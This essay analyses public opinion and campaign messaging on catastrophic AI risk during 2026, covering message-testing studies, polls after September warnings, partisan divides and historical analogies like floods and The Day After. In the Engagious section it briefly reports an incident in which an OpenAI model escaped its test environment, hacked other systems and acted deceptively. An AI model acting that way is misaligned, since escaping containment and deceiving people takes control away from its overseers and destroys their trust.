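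The legislators responsible have had mixed results since. Fiefia kept criticising the industry's money and won his race for the Utah Senate in June 2026. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* describes Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, as "despised" by many backers of the industry's largest super PAC. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Rogelberg (2026) reports in Fortune that two AI companies had spent $27 million on that contest, and that the winner, Micah Lasher, rebuked both in his victory speech. Because the issue has low salience, legislators who back AI safety can make rich enemies without gaining many voters who will reward them for it.

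Hashim thinks the midterms have made a law on AI oversight more likely. If the Democrats end up with 56 senators, they will need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He expects a law early in 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, although President Trump would have to sign it. Such a law would be the clearest sign yet that the priority gap need not prevent strong oversight, because voters elected this Congress mainly for other reasons.

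Voters' new interest in AI could also lead to restrictions on data centres rather than oversight of AI models. Before the election, Leicht warned in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that rising salience can fade unless it becomes attached to popular policy ideas. Restrictions on data centres are popular, concrete and already spreading. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. Moratoria might slow AI development, but they wouldn't require anyone to test a model or report a dangerous failure. Congress could satisfy much of the demand voters expressed in 2026 by keeping data centres away from people's homes and lowering their electricity bills, without addressing the risk of extinction.

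## Which messages change minds about catastrophic AI risk?

Campaigners who want laws to reduce catastrophic AI risk face a public that is angrier about data centres, jobs and chatbots. They can build on those concerns and hope that the resulting laws also make extinction less likely, or they can talk about extinction directly. Supporters of both approaches believe that AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about which approach will get other people to act.

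### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians will stand up to a powerful industry only if the public ranks an issue highly, and that years of prominent warnings about extinction have not made AI a higher priority. They propose starting with harms that people already recognise, such as threats to jobs, mental health and relationships, and directing public pressure towards broad rules. A law prompted by suicides linked to chatbots could require testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules and inspectors could later deal with more dangerous systems. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were also separate issues before they became a single cause, "the environment".

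*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a British precedent. After the schoolgirl Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful posts Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The debate moved from harmful posts to platform design, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which ministers have kept extending. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also argues that the movement may need a broader base to get what it wants.

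The weakness of this approach is that starting with everyday harms may not lead to action on catastrophic risks. The Online Safety Act has expanded a great deal but still covers only online harms. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their strategy could achieve age limits for chatbots and go no further, and the local votes against data centres show how easily the public can direct its anger at something that has little to do with extinction.

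### The case for saying it outright

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, takes the other side. Its president, Nate Soares, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so if campaigners treat belief in extinction risk as shameful, others will too.

Soares's main example is California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks the bill ended up asking for little more than annual safety reports and that politicians took it for ordinary red tape. He argues that the request looked "fishy" because someone who really believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for annual reports. A friend who helped write the bill concluded instead that it might have passed if it had been a little weaker. Soares admits that the episode fits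 both views.

He puts more weight on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a good result for a book with such an alarming title. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and endorsers' opinions are a poor guide to voters' opinions.

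ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays YouTube creators to spread its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one such video had 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 in total. One title was "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The view counts suggest that many people will click on a video about their own death, but they don't measure whether it changes their minds.

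The two strategies conflict less when they have different audiences. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises ControlAI for using the extinction argument to win over more than 100 British parliamentarians. A legislator who finds the argument convincing can propose a law, whereas a popular movement needs thousands of people to turn up.

Trends in public opinion don't establish what works on those thousands. The essay cites a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation for its claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite the warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at that foundation, cite its survey as evidence that such concern has held steady at around 60%.

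### Eighteen messages in competition

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

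A simple way to score a message in such a test is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. People saw each message about 3,500 times. If they chose at random, every message would score about zero.

People found messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to choose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

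The message about weapons did better than those about inequality and mental health, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Because an AI-designed plague would also be a catastrophe, this result complicates the usual summary that messages about catastrophe don't persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues think world events had put weapons on people's minds. People may also find it easier to believe in a weapon than in a machine that wipes out humanity.

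Forced choices are good for ranking messages, because respondents can't call all of them compelling. But they produce a ranking even if every message works or none does. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction would get 11. If everyone could sense that small difference, the jobs message would win every comparison between the two, and the gap would look enormous.

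The test also had no group that saw no messages, and nobody had a chance to sign anything. Respondents were guessing what would move them, which people aren't always good at. The messages were roughly the same length, which may have put the extinction message at a disadvantage, since most people need no argument to believe that AI could take jobs. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues and were arguing for a strategy, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the result, but this isn't a reason to dismiss it.

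Participants in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs, the winning theme, but seldom connected the threat to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A successful jobs message might therefore lead people to take evening classes rather than write to their senator. Children may be the safer theme, because the three messages about them scored more consistently than those on any other theme and also appealed to people without children.

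### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to measure action as well as opinion. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between passive concern and active participation. The organisation planned to show different people different AI harms and see whether they would then act, for example by signing a petition.

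*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a contest between messages. But the top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores each harm relative to the most effective one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted. The one-quarter signing rate combines readers of all the harms, so it can't show whether fewer people signed after reading about extinction. If the trial kept to the eight groups in the proposal, about 430 people read about each harm, which is enough to detect a difference of about eight percentage points in signing, but not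 a much smaller one.

In Britain, messages about jobs did much worse against messages about environmental harms than they did against any theme in the American test, which did not cover the environment. Messages about extinction ranked last in both countries. The two tests used quite different methods, so the low ranking is probably not due to either method alone.

The essay also compares a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, the group's largest, and more than 1,800 signed the petition. This comparison is less useful because going to a protest takes much more time than signing a petition. The petition also had a realistic goal, and the project was dropped.

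### What warnings do to beliefs

People may rank a message last and still believe it when they read it. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about extinction can make a catastrophe more believable without consistently lowering concern about present harms. People remained much more worried about present problems even after reading such headlines, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

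This is reassuring for anyone who wants to talk about extinction without undermining campaigns on bias or jobs. But campaigns on jobs may not increase concern about extinction, and could even reduce it. That matters for the strategy of starting with everyday harms, which depends on people eventually supporting rules that cover both.

A longer warning had a larger effect on some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it, and found little effect. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave a "Doomsday" group of 97 people excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms, and questioned them before and after reading.

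Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if people's views changed with how probable they are if views stayed the same. The factor was about 37 for confidence in safety testing, which fell, so someone who had thought a change as likely as not should now be about 97% sure there was one. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's overall impact on society, which people came to see more negatively. The evidence favoured no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers, and it was inconclusive on loss of control, the fear most closely related to extinction.

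The result for social impact is the most trustworthy because people answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the questions after the reading differed from those before it, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions about testing tended to draw gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. A comparison with the other 718 participants, who read neutral articles, could have tested for this, but the analysis compared the Doomsday group's answers only with its own earlier ones.

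### An evening at Harvard

The most direct test of Soares's approach took place at Harvard University in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes about his book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

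*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's estimates of the risk before and after the event. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 didn't change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the study used the midpoint of each, so the smallest possible rise in the median was 20 points.

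The change depended on how much people already knew about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most, which is encouraging for the direct approach because most voters are newcomers too. But this self-selected audience included only 15 of them. About 180 people attended, and those who skipped one of the surveys may have been less impressed. The survey was anonymous, but some respondents may still have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves.

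Almost all participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the number who agreed rose by only two or three. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%. But campaigners already have this kind of agreement, since 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a national poll in July 2023.

### Present harms first, then catastrophe

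Campaigners can also put both messages in one script. Engagious, an American message-testing firm, tested this in July and August 2026 on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who registered their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to catastrophe, and ended with proposals such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch".

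The first version supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This casts some doubt on Soares's advice to cite Nobel laureates, leading researchers and the heads of AI labs to anyone who is dismissive, at least as it applies to the lab heads.

The second version replaced the executives with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

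The incident may explain the improvement, but the new script differed in other ways too. It included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. These were focus groups, not a randomised trial. No group heard about catastrophe first, so the test can't show that starting with present harms helped.

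In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for testing AI without convincing people that it could kill everyone. They might still need to convince them if the measures became expensive, because people who expect only moderate harm have less reason to pay for protection.

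### Making the risk personal

Charities have long featured a single victim in their appeals. One of the mental-health messages tested by Trippenbach and colleagues also featured one person, a user who said an AI that had been a good therapist made them doubt what was real. It scored low enough to pull down the average for its theme, while the other two mental-health messages scored about zero. One sentence with no name or face is a weak test of whether a single victim persuades people, but the result fits the larger replications in which one identified victim raised no more money than many victims did. An AI catastrophe has no victims yet, so campaigners would have to invent one.

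Messages could instead cast the reader as the victim. Ashkinaze and colleagues built an AI writing system that did this for science funding and satellite security. In each study, some people wrote a personal story, some read an expert's story, and others wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. These are the effects relative to the unrelated-writing group, in standard deviations. The figures for the expert's stories come from subtracting one published comparison from another.

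| Topic | Type of story | Closeness of the risk | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Science funding | Personal | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Satellite security | Expert's | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Satellite security | Personal | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The experts' stories made both risks feel much closer but hardly changed support for action. Personal stories made them feel even closer, but substantially raised support only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. AI is now constantly in the news, so personal stories about it might have as little effect as those about science funding. Such stories might work better on people who have never thought about an AI catastrophe. Among participants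 who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did, but it made almost no difference among the rest.

The satellite study measured support partly by asking whether people would vote against a candidate or ballot measure that cut funding for satellite security. Such intentions rose by 0.41 standard deviations more with the personal story than with the expert's. These intentions come close to political demand, but participants stated them soon after writing and didn't have to weigh satellite security against the cost of living.

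With personal stories, some participants also became so absorbed in their own medical predicament that they lost sight of science funding as a policy. This problem accounted for 13% of the substantive complaints in that study. The workers who thought of retraining rather than politics had likewise focused on their own situation. In the satellite study, 37% of the complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". People would probably find a story about the end of humanity even harder to believe.

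### Which gaps the messages narrow

A message can change people's minds and still widen their priority gap. Someone who reads about extinction and becomes more worried, but still votes based on food prices, has a wider gap than before. If the message makes her more worried for humanity but no more worried for herself, it also widens her personal-societal gap.

| Approach | What changed | Gap narrowed |
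|---|---|---|
| Messages about jobs and children | Nothing measured, though people preferred them | None shown |
| Reading about a harm, then a petition | Willingness to act, most for environmental harms | Perhaps the priority gap |
| Headlines about extinction | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | None shown |
| Long warning text | Opinion of AI's impact on society | None shown |
| Talk and debate | Estimated chance of catastrophe | None shown |
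| Present harms, a real incident, then catastrophe | How plausible catastrophe seemed | None shown |
| Story about one's own life | How close other collective risks felt | Probably the personal-societal gap |

The petition trial is the strongest evidence that a message narrowed the priority gap, because it measured what people did, although signing a petition at the end of a study takes little effort. Personal stories probably narrowed the personal-societal gap for science funding and satellites. To confirm this and learn whether it holds for AI, researchers would have to measure worry for oneself and worry for society separately, and repeat the test with AI. None of these studies varied the number of people who would die, so they don't show whether any message narrows the scale gap.

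It is also unclear how long these effects last. Ashkinaze and colleagues questioned people immediately after the task, Hou and colleagues did so in the same session, and the Harvard audience answered the same evening. Evidence from other political messages is mixed. Seth Hill and colleagues found in 2013 that most of the effect of American campaign advertisements faded quickly, although some of the effect of presidential advertising lasted at least six weeks. Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces changed readers' views on policy for at least a month. An hour of argument about extinction is more like an opinion piece than a 30-second advertisement, so the change at Harvard may have outlasted the evening, but the study included no later survey of the audience.

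## Do accidents, public warnings and personal experience have lasting effects?

Events may have more lasting effects than messages. Jain thinks the dangers of AI will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. A stronger claim is that only events can close the gap between what people believe about AI and what they do about it. AI has caused no catastrophe, so the best long-term evidence comes from older dangers. Researchers have tracked people's purchases for years after a flood, and their views in the weeks after a frightening film about nuclear war.

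### Nine years after a flood

American home insurance doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which stays nearly the same after a flood, so if more people then buy insurance, they have probably become more worried about the next flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used this to measure how long the worry lasts. He studied 643 floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster, and compared 18 years of insurance records from communities that were hit with records from communities that weren't.

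After a flood, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by up to 9%, so a town with 1,000 insured households would have about 90 more at the peak. The share then steadily declined, and after nine years the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The rise was the same whether the flood had done a lot of damage per person or a little.

If people estimated flood risk from the whole record, a new flood would have a lasting effect on their estimates. Suppose two towns have each flooded five times in 50 years, and one floods again the next year. Its residents would then put the yearly chance of a flood at 6 in 51, a fifth higher than the other town's 5 in 51. After nine more years without a flood in either town, the estimates would be 6 in 60 and 5 in 60, so the first would still be a fifth higher. But real homeowners behaved as if the extra flood no longer counted. Gallagher suggests that people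 forget, or that those who remember the flood move away and newcomers consider only the years they have lived there. Insurance take-up returned to normal faster in growing communities, which supports the second explanation.

News coverage spread the effect to people in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. They also bought more insurance, but their response was a third as large as in the flooded communities. It lasted six years and didn't depend on how far away the flood was, or on whether the flooded community had a similar history of flooding. An AI accident could likewise frighten people far away, even if they learned nothing from it about their own danger.

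Most of the increase in insurance after floods was temporary, even though the danger is familiar and homeowners can protect themselves simply by buying a policy. Gallagher notes that automatic renewal or multi-year policies could keep insurance at the higher level. A law passed soon after an AI accident would work similarly, because it would stay in force after the public lost interest.

### The night 80 million people watched a nuclear war

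The television film *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with influencing opinion and policy, but studies of its audience had more mixed results.

Americans' attitudes to nuclear war looked a lot like their attitudes to AI today. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. In one local survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third. Around 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, and 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it beyond telling pollsters that they supported a freeze. Fiske compared them to a friend who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer and went about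 her normal life.

The film made people think about nuclear war much more, but this faded after several weeks. Viewers became gloomier about food, medical care and their own survival after an attack, and some worried more for at least a couple of weeks. Their views on nuclear policy didn't change. Fiske cites more than a dozen studies that agree on this, with surveys taken from minutes to months after the broadcast. Support for a freeze had little room to grow, and the film didn't recommend any policy.

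In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. They also found no change in views on weapons or nuclear war, and no sign of a new protest movement. Surprisingly, the film helped President Reagan, whose nuclear policies the freeze movement opposed. Frightened people may rally behind whoever is in charge. His secretary of state also went on television right after the film to argue that the government's existing policy was meant to prevent such a war.

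Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. People changed their estimates of how likely a nuclear war was and felt less able to help prevent one, whereas Fiske's review had reported essentially no effect on either. Schofield and Pavelchak argue that opinion polls understated the film's influence because they concentrated on government policy. That explains why the polls missed some changes, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Fiske, who also considered studies of people's sense of their own influence.

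Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film, probably because of the enormous publicity around it. A study that compared only viewers with non-viewers would therefore have underestimated the film's effect.

Although people felt less able to prevent a war, more of them intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched the film. Some did call a toll-free number or contact antinuclear groups, but mainly to ask for information. Fiske's account of activists suggests why most did no more than that. Activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger than other people's. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often and in believing that citizens could prevent it. The film made people think about nuclear war more often for a few weeks, but it may have weakened their belief that they could prevent it.

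The film may have had more influence through one viewer, Ronald Reagan. He wrote in his memoirs that it left him greatly depressed and determined to prevent nuclear war, though he still deployed new missiles in Europe.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said publicly that the risk of AI causing human extinction within a decade was more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

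The warnings make a rather poor natural experiment because they reached the whole country at once, whereas Gallagher could compare flooded towns with dry ones. The alternative is to compare answers to the same question before and after the warnings, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

In the longest series, YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives between 2023 and 2026. Those readings are three years apart, so much of the rise may have come before September. AI also improved greatly over that time, and many more people began using it.

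Two other polls, both by YouGov, are more closely tied to the warnings. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes the mood in Britain after the same warnings. Britain had no midterm elections, so the American campaign probably doesn't fully explain the growing worry.

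In Quinnipiac University polls, 53% of respondents said in late September that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. Sampling error could shift the difference by about four points either way, so a small real rise is possible but a large one is unlikely. If people became more worried about humanity in September, they apparently didn't expect more harm in their own lives, and the gap between personal and societal worry widened. But the question is a poor measure of how much personal danger people see in extinction. Someone who uses AI to plan meals and thinks it may kill her in ten years could truthfully say that it does her more good than harm day to day.

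Other September polls measured how worried people were just after the warnings, but not how much their worry had changed. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity, 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% saw little or no risk. The two-thirds figure isn't evidence of a rise since June, when 27% of voters told Jain's pollsters that extinction was likely, because people can see a moderate chance of extinction without thinking it likely. About a quarter of the Politico respondents thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

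CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac had people choose between the two, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. The resignation and the estimate of extinction risk had not made rogue AI the public's greater fear.

The polls found fairly similar views on what should be done. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Some people who agree to a pause would probably choose a weaker measure if a pollster offered one.

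### Whether the rise lasted

The warnings may have made people more worried without making AI a higher priority. In the AP-NORC poll of 8 to 12 October, reported by EconoTimes, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote. That figure can't be compared with the 6% in Jain's June poll, which allowed only two answers. And AI was already climbing the rankings in January, long before the warnings.

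In October, pollsters asked people what would decide their votes, not whether they feared extinction, so those polls can't show whether that fear lasted either. Pollsters also tend to ask about AI when it is in the news, so there are many polls from times of alarm and few from calmer weeks.

Regular surveys would avoid this problem. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports how about 1,300 adults answered a set of core questions about AI in February and March 2026, and how a similar number answered the same questions in June and July. Both surveys came before the warnings. If the centre repeated those questions in a quiet month, it could distinguish a lasting change in opinion from a few weeks of alarm.

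The response to *The Day After* suggests that the extra attention would have faded by election day, about eight weeks after the resignation. But the film was a single broadcast, and AI keeps making news. Gallagher found that when a community flooded more than once, flood insurance coverage rose after each flood and then declined. If alarming AI incidents happen every few weeks, people may not have time to forget one before the next.

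### When one party worries more

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity. By 2026 the two sides had separated on most questions about the danger:

| Poll | Answer | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
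| Politico, reported by Landymore | At least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity | 70% | 60% |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | Development should pause | 58% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The parties are closest on whether AI could destroy humanity, and the same share of Harris and Trump voters were almost certain that it could. They differ more on how serious the risks are and how fast development should go.

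Some of this division is older than the September warnings. According to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned in March that some technology would end the human race. The warnings may still have added to the division, because most of the alarming news in September came from people at AI companies. In the focus groups behind Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), warnings from the heads of those companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

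Party conflict could narrow the priority gap, because politicians campaign on issues that divide them from their opponents, and voters then hear about those issues more often. But it could also create opposition. Fiske describes a general finding that when an issue is on people's minds, their reactions become more extreme in whatever direction they already leaned. A Republican who had never thought about AI safety might start to oppose it after hearing Democrats demand it.

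Party conflict could make AI a far more important issue to voters and still give their representative a reason to vote against oversight. In the imaginary district with 300,000 voters, 86% supported safety standards, and the representative lost 60 fewer votes by backing them than by opposing them. Suppose party conflict triples the share of supporters who would change their vote over the issue, from 1% to 3%, but reduces support to 65%. If 6% of opponents would still switch, the representative would lose 5,850 votes by opposing the standards and 6,300 by backing them.

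Public opinion on climate change followed a similar course in the United States. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap showed in 2011 that liberals and conservatives had moved further apart on global warming over the previous decade, while scientists became more certain that humans were causing it.

AI has not become that partisan. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about competing with other countries and limiting environmental harm. Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more, 21% trusting the Republicans more and 39% trusting neither.

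The disagreement about the environment shows that people can share a worry without agreeing on policy. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll in which concern about AI's environmental impact had grown in both parties over the past year. People in both parties may worry about the water a data centre uses, but Republicans may still not want the federal government to act.

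### From personal harm to fear of catastrophe

Losing a job to AI, finding that a chatbot has harmed one's child, or living beside a data centre could make a person more worried about AI in general. But these experiences are not equally good evidence that AI might cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a mother puts the chance of AI eventually escaping human control at 5%. A new data centre then raises her electricity bill. It would do that whether or not AI is controllable, so her estimate should stay at 5%. Later, a chatbot encourages her son to hurt himself, despite its maker's safeguards. If she thinks such a failure is twice as likely in a world where AI will escape control as in one where it won't, her estimate should become

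(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. If people who live near data centres worry about noise and bills but no more than others about extinction, they are not necessarily missing anything.

People don't always reason like this. The television viewers in Gallagher's study reacted to distant floods whether or not the floods were relevant, so an upsetting experience with AI might also raise fears about unrelated AI risks. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after reports of suicides linked to chatbots, which suggests that some people saw a problem bigger than one product, but not that they began to fear a catastrophe.

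Research on unemployment suggests that losing a job may have only a narrow effect on political views. Yotam Margalit followed Americans through the Great Recession and reported in 2013 that those who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending. The change was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but it faded as people's employment situations improved. An accountant replaced by software might similarly want better unemployment benefits until she finds work, without ever wanting the government to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

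Personal experience can affect beliefs about a global danger, though perhaps not by much. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin found in 2012 that Americans were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming when local temperatures were three degrees Fahrenheit above normal. Losing a job to AI resembles an AI takeover much less closely than a hot week resembles the effects of global warming.

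Long experience may have a more lasting effect than a single event. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel showed in 2011 that Americans who had lived through years of poor stock-market returns were less willing to own shares. The effect could last for decades, although recent years mattered most. People who compete with AI for much of their working lives might therefore stay wary of it long after they have forgotten the warnings of September 2026.

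Working in technology seems to make people more certain of their views on human extinction, but hardly more afraid of it. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. About 6% of those who had worked in the industry gave neither a concerned nor an unconcerned answer, compared with 14% of all adults.

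In September, 72% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they would oppose a data centre in their community, and opponents won nearly all the local votes in November. These wins may not make anyone more afraid of extinction, but they could show residents that they have some power over AI companies. The same belief in their own influence set antinuclear activists apart from people who were merely frightened.
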